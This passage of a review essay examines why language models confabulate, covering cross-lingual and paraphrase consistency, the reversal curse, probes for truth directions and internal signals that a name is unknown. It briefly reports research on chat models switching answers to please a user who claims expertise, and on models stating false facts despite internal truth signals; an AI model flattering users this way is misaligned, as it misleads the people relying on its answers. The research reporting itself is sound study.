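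The colour test comes closer to measuring confabulation because most of its questions about one-colour objects have a right answer. But the model must choose among 11 colours and can't abstain. A model that gives "red" a slightly higher probability than "brown" for picnic baskets wouldn't necessarily tell a user that picnic baskets are red.

### Knowing about colour without seeing it

Text may contain most of what can be said about the perceptible world, because people who can perceive it wrote the text. People born blind are the natural test case. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* reviews earlier research and reports that blind and sighted adults give almost indistinguishable judgements of how similar visual words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse" are in meaning. Blind children and adults also use colour words appropriately. *Towards Strong Inference in Research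 on Embodiment* reports that blind people's knowledge closely resembles sighted people's, even for objects and events that people typically learn about by sight.

*Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* found that models could predict people's judgements about sensations from text, and takes this as support for the idea that people without a sense can learn a great deal about it through language. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the same colour codes in English and in Russian, it divided them into different colour categories, so its answers depended on the language as well as the colour.

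A defender of the perceptual prediction can reply that, unlike the octopus, blind people can touch, hear and smell, move around among the things people talk about, and ask questions. On Harnad's account, they have plenty of grounded words from which to build an understanding of "red". This seems right. Blind people show that a learner can pick up facts about colour without sight, but not that a learner could do so without any senses. GPT-3 and PaLM are better evidence on that point, since they had only text and still learned the typical colours of most objects.

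The prediction might be more accurate if it were about what people find hard to put into words. Chen and colleagues suggest that smell and taste are difficult to describe, which would make them harder to learn from text. But a confabulation is a statement, so if nobody can describe exactly how a mango differs from a papaya in taste, a model can't easily make a specific false claim about the difference either. That leaves facts people could easily state but rarely do, such as whether frying fish is louder than steaming it. Models may well get those wrong more often, but the frequency account predicts the same errors.

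## Do models give the same answer when a fact is reworded?

The wording prediction concerns questions that ask for the same fact in different words. Someone who knows that Friedrich Schiller was born in 1759 can answer "When was Schiller born?" and "What was Schiller's year of birth?" and, if she speaks German, "Wann wurde Schiller geboren?" A system that had learned only which strings tend to follow which might get one of these right and another wrong. Of the six predictions, this one follows most directly from Mácha's claim that models do not represent propositions, because all three questions are about the same proposition.

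### One question in several forms

Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, turned this idea into a test. They start from the logician Gottlob Frege's observation that "the morning star" and "the evening star" present the same planet, Venus, in different ways. Anyone who knows that both names refer to Venus should give the same answers about it under either name. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 a question, had it paraphrase the question or translate it into German, Italian, Dutch or Swedish, and then asked it the new version. They used the model's own rewordings because we can expect its answers to match only if it treats the two versions as having the same meaning.

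The score measures only whether a model's answers agree, so a model that gives the capital of Morocco as "Marrakesh" in English and "Marrakesch" in German counts as consistent, although the capital is Rabat. Because GPT-3.5's output is partly random, the researchers asked each English question twice in the same words to measure how often its answers agreed.

Agreement between paraphrases was lowest for questions about Olympic downhill skiing. GPT-3.5's answers matched 88.9% of the time when it received the same question twice, but only 61.5% of the time when the second question was a paraphrase. For one medal from 1988, it named Brigitte Oertli for the original question and Karin Dedler for the paraphrase.

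Bad translation explains little of the disagreement between languages. Native speakers judged most of the translated instructions correct. When Ohmer and colleagues kept only the best-rated translations on four standard language tests, consistency rose or fell by less than 3 percentage points. When they replaced the model's translations with reference translations, consistency fell in six of seven cases. They conclude that the model's understanding depends on form.

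The skiing result is weaker evidence for this than it looks. GPT-3.5 got fewer than 38% of the downhill questions right in any wording, so it probably had no firm answer to many of them. Its high agreement on repeated questions doesn't rule out guessing, because the researchers had set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to 0.2. At that setting, a model that leans 60 to 40 towards one of two names gives that name about 88% of the time. A new wording may shift the balance slightly, which can be enough to change the answer. The frequency account predicts weak preferences like this about obscure medallists.

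Well-documented facts are a better test, and GPT-3.5 was consistent on them. It gave the right atomic number for a chemical symbol nearly every time, in both English versions and in all four other languages. Ohmer and colleagues left these questions out of their consistency results because a model that is always right will necessarily be consistent. They also stress that perfect consistency would not prove a shared meaning, since a model could learn the answer separately in each form. Such separate learning is plausible for different languages but less so for a paraphrase.

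The frequency account fits the results for sums less well. Ohmer and colleagues wrote the numbers out in words, as in "three hundred seventy-five plus twenty-three", and GPT-3.5 was far more accurate in English than in the other languages. The sums are the same in every language, so how often texts state the fact cannot explain the gap. The researchers suggest that written-out numbers are rare in the training text, which would mean that the wording is rare rather than the fact.

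GPT-3.5 also tended to do relatively better when the language of a question matched its subject. On Dutch writers' years of birth, its accuracy in Dutch was almost 4 points above its average across the five languages. Ohmer and colleagues treat this as direct evidence of dependence on form, because a model that has learned a fact should be able to give it in every language it has mastered. The result suggests that some of what the model learned from Dutch text stayed tied to Dutch. But the result would also follow if accuracy depended on how often the training text states a fact in each language.

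### Disagreement in newer models

Plain rewording seems to matter less in newer models, at least on average. Calderon and colleagues asked models about each Wikipedia fact twice, once in words close to the original article and once in more natural words. They ran 104 statistical comparisons, covering 13 models with and without step-by-step reasoning, and found no significant effect of phrasing. However, they compared overall performance, and a model could get 40 of 100 facts right with each wording without getting the same 40 right. Ohmer and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-3.5, which often had similar accuracy across wordings even though its answers differed.

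How a study counts wrong answers also affects the result. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) compares a model's answer to a short question about one fact with its answer to a long question covering several facts. Its alignment score treats two wrong answers as consistent even if they differ. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave Adam Kalai's birthday as 3 July and then as 15 June, both wrong. These answers are consistent under that score but inconsistent under Ohmer and colleagues' rule.

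Models still answer the same question differently in different languages. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* put the same questions to 30 models in six languages. Larger models were more accurate, but several with more than 20 billion parameters did noticeably better in some languages than in others. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) measured how much answers differed between languages in four models, including Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 3. It sampled 20 answers to each question in each language, then calculated a distance between the answers for each pair of languages. A distance of 0 means the mix of answers was the same in both. The average distance ranged from 0.13 for Spanish and Swedish to 0.28 for Bulgarian and Korean.

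The distance varied more with the kind of fact than with the pair of languages. It was 0.13 for capitals, 0.40 for people's cities of origin and 0.41 for their occupations. This is roughly what the frequency account predicts, since texts in every language state the capital of France, while few texts in Bulgarian give the home town of a minor Korean politician. But rarity may not be the only cause. A person can be both a lawyer and a novelist, so the occupations given in two languages can differ without either being false. Separating these causes would require counting how often the training text states each fact in each language.

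Training can reduce the disagreement. *PolyFact* (Von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) compared several training methods on 60,000 facts in 12 languages. Ordinary training on correct answers raised accuracy the most, but another method raised consistency the most. That method's gains did not carry over to answers that models wrote freely. A third method, which rewarded the model jointly across languages, transferred best to free answers and to languages outside the training set. It is hard to see why agreement would need special training if models stored each fact once, independently of language.

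### The reversal curse

Models fail most dramatically when rewording changes the order in which a sentence mentions two things. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 further on facts about invented celebrities, such as "Uriah Hawthorne", the composer of "Abyssal Melodies". For 30 celebrities the name always came before the description, and for another 30 the description always came first. Each of these facts appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept its order. A third group of facts appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such statements are reversible. The researchers then asked the model questions that were not in the training text.

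| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order | Reverse order, with the statement in the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% | 100% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

These scores are from the largest GPT-3 model. After training on sentences that put the name before the description, the model was no more likely to produce the right name from the description than a random name. It did well on new phrasings that kept the order, especially when the answer was a name. In this experiment, the wording prediction therefore holds when the order is reversed but mostly fails when the order is kept.

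The test is fair only if the statement is an identity. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" does not always follow from "A is B". For example, every poodle is a dog, but not every dog is a poodle. Berglund and colleagues avoided this problem by writing descriptions that each fit only one person.

They found a similar asymmetry for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when asked about the parents it had named, it identified the celebrity child only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Tom Cruise as her son. The prompt allowed GPT-4 to answer "I don't know", so an unknown share of the failures were abstentions, not confabulations. OpenAI may also have trained it to avoid discussing private individuals, although base models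 without such training showed the same asymmetry.

Rarity probably explains why the problem shows up more with Pfeiffer than with famous facts. Texts mention many well-known facts in both orders, which hides any inability to reverse them. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that even trillions of words do not remove the problem because of Zipf's law, by which a few items account for most mentions and most items are rare. But a count that ignores order would predict equal accuracy in both directions, and accuracy was not equal in the experiment with invented celebrities. Frequency can explain that result only if each direction is counted separately, which means that what a model learns depends on how the text words a fact.

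Current models do much better on real facts. Calderon and colleagues tested GPT-5 on facts it had stored. Without step-by-step reasoning, it recalled 82.9% of them when the question followed the order of the original article and 74% when the question was reversed. Reasoning cut the gap from 9 points to 2. But the facts come from Wikipedia, and GPT-5 may have been trained on many of them in both orders. The result therefore does not show that newer models have become better at reversing facts that appeared in only one order in their training data.

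### When the statement is in the prompt

Models can reverse a statement that is in their prompt. Berglund and colleagues found this for GPT-3 with one statement at a time, and Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) found it on a larger scale in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They put the entire set of sentences about invented celebrities into the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the model handled the reversals almost perfectly. When they trained the model on the same sentences instead, its accuracy on reversals was near zero.

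This is strong evidence against one version of the form-meaning explanation, in which a model cannot treat "A is B" and "B is A" as equivalent because it processes them as different strings. The model treats them as equivalent when they are in its prompt, but fails to apply the equivalence to text it was trained on.

The failure is also less complete when facts support one another. Lampinen and colleagues trained the model on short articles containing invented facts about categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of the real ones. The model then reversed statements more often than chance. If the text says that birds include eagles and also that eagles have wings, the second statement is another clue that an eagle is a bird. Adding rephrasings and reversals that a model had generated from the original sentences improved the results much further.

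### Why training runs one way

Berglund and colleagues suggest that this happens because training on "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" makes "Mary Stone" more likely after "Tom Smith's wife". Nothing in that step makes "Tom Smith" more likely after "Mary Stone's husband". Consistent with this, *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, which is trained partly by filling gaps in text, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%.

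Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested which part of gap-filling matters. They trained models to restore hidden words. The early model BERT then reversed 86.4% of the facts about invented celebrities, and a version of Gemma 3 reversed 45.0%. When the researchers never hid the celebrity's name, so that the models never had to predict it, both scores fell to zero. Gap-filling alone apparently doesn't prevent reversal failures, since *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes them in models that fill gaps anywhere in a text.

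A different experiment traces part of the problem to names. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, trained small transformers on invented facts in which each person had a single unique code instead of a name. The training also included many other facts stated in both directions. The models reversed facts well, scoring between 0.81 and 0.975 on a scale where 1 means the right answer always ranked first. Accuracy was 0.0% when each person instead had a two-token name that partly overlapped with other people's names.

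Wang and Sun suggest two reasons. The first is that a model represents a person differently when it reads the name than when it is about to produce it, and does not connect the two representations. The second is that learning about one person disturbs what the model has stored about others with similar names. A design that predicted internal representations instead of names did much better, and separate memory slots for each name improved it further. But Wang and Sun tailored both changes to this task, and the memory slots would cause trouble wherever one thing has two names, such as the morning star, which is also the evening star.

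This problem comes from form, since it appears when names replace codes. But the models didn't need grounding to avoid it, because the codes referred to nothing and gave them no more contact with the world. They needed a consistent internal label for each person.

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the form of a sentence can matter. The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on invented marriages, always stated from the wife's side. When they added sentences such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", which do not reveal whom anyone married, accuracy on questions asked from the husband's side rose from zero to about 50%. The plainer "The name of Alice is Alice" did not help. Accuracy also depended on the length of the names, which has nothing to do with who is married to whom.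 It was nearly 100% if each name was a one-token number but only 10% if it was three tokens long.

### Missing or out of reach

Inconsistent answers could mean either that a model has stored no proposition, only links from some strings to others, or that it has stored the fact but can retrieve it only when the question is worded in certain ways. Accuracy on ordinary questions can't distinguish these explanations, because both predict the same mistakes.

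Calderon and colleagues prefer the access explanation, partly because of a multiple-choice test. When models could choose from four options, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. The researchers infer that the models had learned the association in both directions. But because the options include the answer, a one-way link is enough to identify it. If asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, with Oasis as an option, the model can start from "Oasis" and check whether it leads to the club, which is the direction it learned. Lampinen and colleagues also scored a few candidate names, but they left the names out of the prompt, and their trained model stayed near zero.

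Reasoning provides better evidence that a model has stored a fact it fails to recall. It recovered 40–65% of the facts that the reasoning models had stored but could not recall directly, and at most about 20% of the facts they had not stored. Models also got some of Hu and colleagues' scientist questions wrong even though they could recall the facts that determined the answers. As with multiple choice, though, a model may answer a reversed question correctly only by thinking of several candidates and checking each in the direction it had learned.

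A more direct approach compares a model's internal states for a fact and its reverse. Coda-Forno and colleagues did this with models that had learned to answer questions in both directions. If the models had stored one fact and used it to answer both questions, the two states should have been closer to each other than to those for unrelated facts. They remained far apart, and a simple classifier could not reliably find a shared pattern linking each fact to its reverse. The models seem to have stored each fact twice, once for each direction. The comparison of distances covered only 20 facts, and the classifier could have missed a more complicated link, but the result shows that consistent answers need not come from a single stored proposition.

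On this evidence, neither explanation is right in its simple form. Models store a good deal of factual information, but much of it seems to consist of links that work better in the direction, and sometimes the language, in which the model learned them. Such links are not propositions in Mácha's sense, which a system could find and change independently of others. They still let a model answer correctly whenever the question follows the direction in which the model learned the fact.

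### How people recall facts

Human memory also depends on cues. Most people recite the alphabet more slowly backwards than forwards, and experiments on memorised lists find the same difficulty. Calderon and colleagues compare models' failures to the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which someone knows a name but cannot produce it until a related thought brings it back. People can also often recognise an answer they failed to recall. We do not usually conclude from such failures that a person never understood the fact, so dependence on wording cannot by itself show that a model lacks meaning.

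The differences between people and models are still large. Berglund and colleagues know of no case in which people fail as completely as GPT-3 did with the invented celebrities. Ohmer and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who speak two languages store the two languages' words separately but their meanings together, so a Dutch speaker who learns a writer's year of birth in English can normally give it in Dutch.

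People with a name on the tip of their tongue also know that it is missing and can say so. Calderon and colleagues told their models to reply with only the answer, and fewer than 5% of the replies were partial answers, refusals or otherwise impossible to mark. So when a model failed to recall a fact it had stored, it nearly always gave a false answer.

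## Do models represent the world and the limits of their knowledge?

A model could detect that a fact is missing, as people do when a name is on the tip of their tongue, only if its internal workings differed between facts it can and can't supply. The no-truth-signal prediction is that models contain no signal of a related difference, the one between true and false statements. Researchers can't settle this from a model's answers, because the model might contain such a signal and not use it. They have to examine the numbers it computes on the way to an answer.

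### Reading activations and changing them

As a transformer processes a sentence, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, has 32 layers and computes 4,096 numbers per token at each one. A probe is a small program that tries to read some property from these numbers. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, train a probe for truth in four steps:

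1. They run the model on 1,116 statements about cities, about half of them true, such as "The city of Paris is in France." They record the activations at the final full stop in one layer.
2. They subtract the average, which leaves a list *h* for each statement that shows how it differs from the others.
3. They look for a list of weights *w* that makes σ(*w*·*h*) close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. Here *w*·*h* means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, and σ, as in Smith and colleagues' formula, turns the result into a number between 0 and 1.
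4. They test the probe on 478 statements that it has not seen.

If activations had only two numbers, with *h* = (2, −1) and *w* = (1.5, 0.5), then *w*·*h* would be 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, and the probe would give the statement a probability of σ(2.5) ≈ 0.92 of being true. The weights *w* define a "truth direction", and the probe gives higher probabilities to statements whose activations lie further along it.

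The usual score for a probe is the AUROC, the chance that it rates a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5, a perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always gets the order backwards scores 0.

Training a probe does not change the model, so a good score shows only that the activations contain the information. The model may not use it. Similarly, a doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the hand, even though the hand does not use that information.

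To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers change its activations while it is running and see whether its output changes. A common method is to add a multiple of a direction *d* to an activation vector *h*, giving *h* + α*d*. If moving *h* along the truth direction makes correct answers more likely, and moving it the same distance in random directions does not, the model probably uses something that lies along the truth direction.

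### Boards, orbits and taxi routes

Researchers trained models on lists of moves in the board game Othello, then used probes to read the positions of the pieces from the models' activations, even though the lists never show the board. In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark reported that they could also use probes to read the latitude and longitude of places, and the dates of events, from language models.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, object that researchers may be able to read several descriptions of the board from the model at once, and a probe can't show which one the model relies on. Results also depend on how the researcher describes the board. Probes that label pieces as black or white give different results from probes that label them as the current player's or the opponent's.

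They propose testing how a model learns something new. They give every Othello position a random label, 0 or 1, train the model further on a few labelled games, and see which labels it gives to other games. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, so a model that relies on positions should give those games the same label. Instead, the models tended to group games by which moves were legal next. The models may still represent the board. They had been trained only to predict legal moves, so it is unsurprising that they used legal moves to learn a new task.

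Vafa and colleagues' other main example is a transformer trained on the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits accurately, even in systems it had not seen. But when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its predictions followed a nonsensical law of gravity instead of Newton's, and that law changed with the sample of data.

This result is awkward for both sides of the dispute about meaning. It shows that a model can predict well without a coherent picture of the world. But the model learned from the planets' coordinates, not from sentences about planets, so learning from words can't be why it missed the law.

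The longest-running dispute is over the transformers in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), which were trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides through Manhattan. When the researchers reconstructed the street map that a model's routes implied, it included streets with physically impossible orientations. Occasional errors could not explain this, because when the researchers added errors to correct routes at the rate the model made them, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

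*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) examined the version trained on random routes and reached a different conclusion. The model's activations contained a highly faithful map of Manhattan, and interventions showed that it used this map to navigate. If so, the bad routes would come from the mechanisms that track the taxi's position and choose the next turn. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) fits this explanation. Transformers with 48 layers did substantially better than shallower ones, while making them wider hardly helped, as expected if the hard part is updating the position step by step. That test left out routes that required unusually long planning, so its results aren't directly comparable with the original ones.

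So an incoherent set of answers does not prove that a model lacks a coherent representation. Nor does a wrong answer prove that a model lacks the relevant fact, since Calderon and colleagues found that large models had stored many of the facts they got wrong.

### Structure that comes from the texts

An internal map might also reflect how people write rather than how the world is. Chan and colleagues counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in a model's training text and found a correlation of 0.62 between the logarithm of a country's mentions and the logarithm of its area. A probe that detected only how often texts mention a country could therefore estimate its area fairly well. It would badly overestimate the area of places that people write about more than their size suggests, such as France.

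Whether a representation comes from the world directly or through texts matters for confabulation only where the two disagree.

Image models provide a partial check, because they learn from photographs rather than text alone. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) reviews evidence that text models and image models arrange things in similar ways. Researchers can compare the two by calculating how similar "cat" is to "dog", "cat" to "truck" and so on within the text model, doing the same for pictures of those things in the image model, and checking whether the two sets of similarities agree. They don't have to match the models' internal numbers directly.

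One study in their review, by Schnaus and colleagues, went further and matched words to pictures without labelled examples, using only the pattern of similarities among the words and among the pictures. Their program correctly classified 51.1% of the images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, where guessing would get 10%.

This is close to Bender and Koller's photograph test, and the data evidently contains some of the connection between words and pictures they thought it lacked. But sorting pictures into ten kinds is much easier than counting the jumping dogs in a photograph, and a model trained only on text has no pictures to match.

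Some researchers think the similarity arises because all such models are converging on the basic structure of reality. Ramidi and Scharp reject this. The similarity might come from the methods that produce the lists of numbers, or it might arise because people with similar brains, living on the same planet, wrote the texts and took the photographs. Whatever its cause, the similarity concerns general categories, so a language model can place cats near dogs, as a model trained on photographs does, and still invent a person's birthday.

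### Telling true statements from false ones

According to Poulis and colleagues, Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that truth directions carried over between topics and sentence structures, which counts against the prediction that models have no truth signal. Other researchers then found that adding the word "not" made some probes fail. Work from 2025 and 2026 explains much of this conflict.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC | Source |
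| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cities, early layers | The same facts with "not" | about 0 | Poulis and colleagues |
| One-step sums, layer 25 | Cities, including negated and combined statements | 0.96 | Poulis and colleagues |
| Counting among two cities | Counting among five cities | 0.57 | Poulis and colleagues |
| Other kinds of truth, Llama 70B base model | Answers changed to please a user | 0.74 | Ying and colleagues |
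| Other kinds of truth, Llama 70B chat model | Answers changed to please a user | 0.62 | Ying and colleagues |

A score near 0 on negated statements is more informative than a score of 0.5 would be. Suppose a probe detects only that "Paris" and "France" go together. It will correctly accept "Paris is in France", but it will also accept "Paris is not in France" and reject "Paris is not in Australia", getting every negated statement backwards. The probe followed this pattern in layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, so it seems to pick up an association between words there, which is all a model could learn if a strict form-meaning argument were correct.

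In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled negation well, which an association detector could not do. A probe trained on equations such as 37 + 15 = 52 could also distinguish true statements about cities from false ones. This result is even harder to explain without a truth signal, because the equations and the statements about cities have almost no words in common.

The signal weakened when the model had to combine several steps, such as counting how many of five cities are in Germany. A probe trained on those harder statements scored 0.82, so some of the information was there, but along a different direction than for simpler facts. Even adding the question "Is the following correct?" before a simple statement made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the original. The harder statements were also longer, and all four models were small (2 to 9 billion parameters).

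In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of them worked well on the other four, but mostly failed on a set of questions where the model had switched from its own answer to one preferred by a user who claimed to be an expert. A probe trained on all the sets together did well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that models contain many truth directions, some general and some specific to one kind of statement.

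The strong form of the prediction that models have no truth signal is therefore wrong. Mácha's narrower claim holds up better, because a direction that changes when someone adds a question differs from a stored proposition with its own truth value.

### How a truth signal can arise from text

The prediction seemed plausible because pretraining never rewards truth. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) show in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* how a truth signal can develop anyway. They suggest that true statements tend to cluster together in text, as do false ones. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to say that the Earth is flat, so detecting that the first claim is false helps a model predict the second.

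Researchers trained small transformers on an artificial language in which every example makes two claims, each linking a subject to one of 512 attributes. In 99% of examples both claims are correct, and in the rest both attributes are random. If the first claim is wrong, the second attribute must therefore be random too, so a model that takes the mistake into account will give the second subject's correct attribute a probability of about 1 in 512, or 0.2%. A model that ignores the mistake will give it about 99%.

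The models memorised the correct attributes within the first 1,000 batches of training. A truth signal that a probe could read appeared only after about 7,500 batches. The tokens referred to nothing, so the signal can't have come from grounding.

The evidence that real falsehoods cluster in this way is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. Pairs of events from the same article were both "false" about twice as often as expected by chance. But the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. An accurate report that a merger fell through contains a "false" event, so the result may show only that negative statements cluster.

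In the artificial language, "true" means whatever the training data most often links to a subject, so a signal learned this way would reflect what the texts say rather than what the world is like. Ying and colleagues found that their probes for ordinary facts also classified fictional statements as true, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor". These probes, too, seem to detect something like agreement with what texts establish about a subject.

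Popular myths are the best test of this. If texts repeat a myth more often than they correct it, a signal that follows texts should mark the myth as true. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested probes on four datasets, including TruthfulQA, which contains many common misconceptions. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B scored at least 0.75 on all four, so the model's activations contain information that separates many myths from the truth. But Haller and colleagues trained the probe for each dataset on examples from that dataset, and a probe trained on myths and corrections could learn how corrections are usually worded. Training a probe on statements about cities and testing it on myths would be more revealing.

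They mainly tested the effect of wording. They added typos, rearranged sentences to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated them into French and Spanish, then trained new probes on the altered sentences. True and false statements became harder to separate as the wording became less like ordinary text. The decline was steepest in the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, and barely noticeable in Gemma 3 4B. This supports the wording prediction more directly than most of the evidence from models' answers, because it concerns the representations themselves. But machine translation errors may explain some of the decline after translation.

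Frequency does not obviously explain which topics held up best. Topics with more typical wording did not reliably hold up better, and well-covered topics such as American history could deteriorate sharply. However, Haller and colleagues measured how predictable the sentences were rather than how often texts state the facts.

Part of the fragility may come from the probes. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) compares probes on 16 models and finds that probes with only two categories, true and false, partly track misleading clues, while probes with more categories do better. A two-category probe classifies every statement as true or false, even one about which the model has learned nothing.

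### Stating a falsehood despite a truth signal

A model that contains a truth signal can still write false sentences, for several reasons.

Timing is one reason a model can write a sentence that its own activations mark as false. Poulis and colleagues read the signal at the full stop, when the statement is complete, but a model that is writing has to choose "Rabat" or "Marrakesh" before then. By the time its activations mark the sentence as false, it has already written the wrong word, and ordinary text prediction carries on. Judging a finished statement is also easier than producing the answer.

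Another reason is that a base model predicts how a text will continue, and some texts are unreliable. Ravfogel and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B sentences about the languages people speak. The probability of the correct answer in the next sentence was about 4.6 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. If their account is right, the truth signal contributes to this error, because the model detects the earlier falsehoods and predicts more of them. When they pushed the activations towards the average for true statements, the correct answer tended to become more likely again.

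Later training can also separate the signal from what the model writes. Ordinary truth probes could partly detect answers that had changed to please a user, with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues suggest that this change may be one reason chat models flatter users more than base models do.

Finally, a direction that a probe can read may have little effect on the output. Ying and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B along various truth directions as it answered 1,024 factual questions, and measured the ratio of the model's probability for the correct answer to its probability for a wrong answer of the same type. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised that ratio by about 5% on average, while the most general direction lowered it by about 7%. Steering had almost no effect where the wrong answer was initially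 more probable, which suggests that steering a model towards truth mostly reinforces answers that were already right.

If a model never learned a fact, as may be the case with Adam Kalai's birthday, it can avoid confabulating about it only if it has a signal that the fact is missing. A truth signal can't help with a fact the model never learned.

### Recognising a name

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a signal of roughly this kind in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a player, for example, as known if the model got at least two facts about the player right, and as unknown if it got everything wrong.

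They found the signal with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each activation down into a few directions from a very large set. They looked for directions that were active at the end of known names but not unknown ones, or the reverse. Some directions separated known from unknown names in all four categories. The "unknown" direction responded to the made-up player Wilson Brown, the nonexistent film *20 Angry Men* and even the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

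Interventions suggest that the models use these directions. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown things, some of which it declined to answer. Strengthening the "unknown" direction made it decline nearly all of them, and removing that direction from the model greatly reduced the refusals. Strengthening the "known" direction made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown. They used random directions as a comparison. The added vectors were very large, about twice the length of the activation, and had weaker effects in two bigger models.

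The "unknown" direction also seems to interfere with recall. Some parts of the model normally retrieve facts by attending to a name, and they attended to the name less when this direction was strong.

The directions came from the base model, which had not been trained to decline questions. Chat training apparently connected this existing familiarity signal to refusal. Training on text alone produced the signal, so a model can represent that it has learned a lot about Michael Jordan without ever having seen him, even in a picture.

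Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, seems to go a step further and treat refusal as the default. Interventions on its activations suggest the following sequence:

1. A question from a user activates features (directions with a recognisable meaning) that favour a reply such as "I can't answer".
2. An unfamiliar name, such as Michael Batkin, leaves these features switched on. Asked which sport Batkin plays, the model apologises and says that it has no record of him.
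3. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates features for well-known people and answerable questions. These suppress the refusal, and the model answers "basketball".

This mechanism can fail because the name can switch off the refusal before the model has found the fact. When a user asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. It declined the same request about a less prominent researcher. Weakening the "known" features in the Karpathy case eventually produced a refusal, and strengthening them in the other case produced an invented paper. These results fit the proposed mechanism well, but they come from only a handful of examples. The interventions also had to be strong, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan.

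### Half-familiar people and works

If this mechanism is common, a chatbot should be most likely to confabulate about people and works whose names are familiar but little has been written about them, or about an obscure detail of someone famous. The table compares this prediction with that of a simple frequency account, based only on how often the fact appears in texts.

| Subject of the question | Fact in the training text | Name recognition expects | Counting the fact alone expects |
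| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone almost no text mentions | Absent | Abstention | No correct answer |
| A moderately well-known researcher | Absent | Confabulation | No correct answer |
| A celebrity | Common | Correct answer | Correct answer |

The count explains why the model lacks the fact in the first two rows, but whether it responds that it doesn't know or invents an answer depends on how familiar the name is. DeepSeek-V3's invented birthdays may be an example, since Adam Kalai has written many papers but few texts are likely to give his date of birth. This is a guess made after seeing the answers.

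The grounding arguments apply no more to the second row than to any other, because people learn birthdays from words whether the person is obscure or famous. The reply that a speaker with real understanding would notice the gap in their knowledge applies equally to the first row, where the model does abstain.

The prediction applies only to models that have learned to decline questions. A base model has no learned refusal to suppress, so it should guess about unknown names too. Without the chat format, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball".

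Ferrando and colleagues did not test half-familiar names, because they discarded any that fell between "known" and "unknown". A direct test would ask a model for facts that its training text never states, such as the birthplaces of people the text mentions 10, 1,000 or 100,000 times. If name recognition controls refusal, the model should abstain less and give more false answers as mentions increase, even though it lacks the fact in every case.

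Familiarity with a name is a crude guide to whether a model has a particular fact, but models may have better ones. Among the questions that the chat model Gemma 2B answered rather than declined, Ferrando and colleagues looked for directions that distinguished right answers from wrong ones, using readings taken before the model began its answer. One such direction was also active in news reports containing phrases such as "remains under investigation" and "was not disclosed". It had an AUROC of 0.73, meaning it would correctly tell a random right answer from a random wrong one about 73% of the time. The model answered these questions even though its internal state already carried some information about whether it would be wrong.

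## Do retrieval, images and feedback reduce confabulation?

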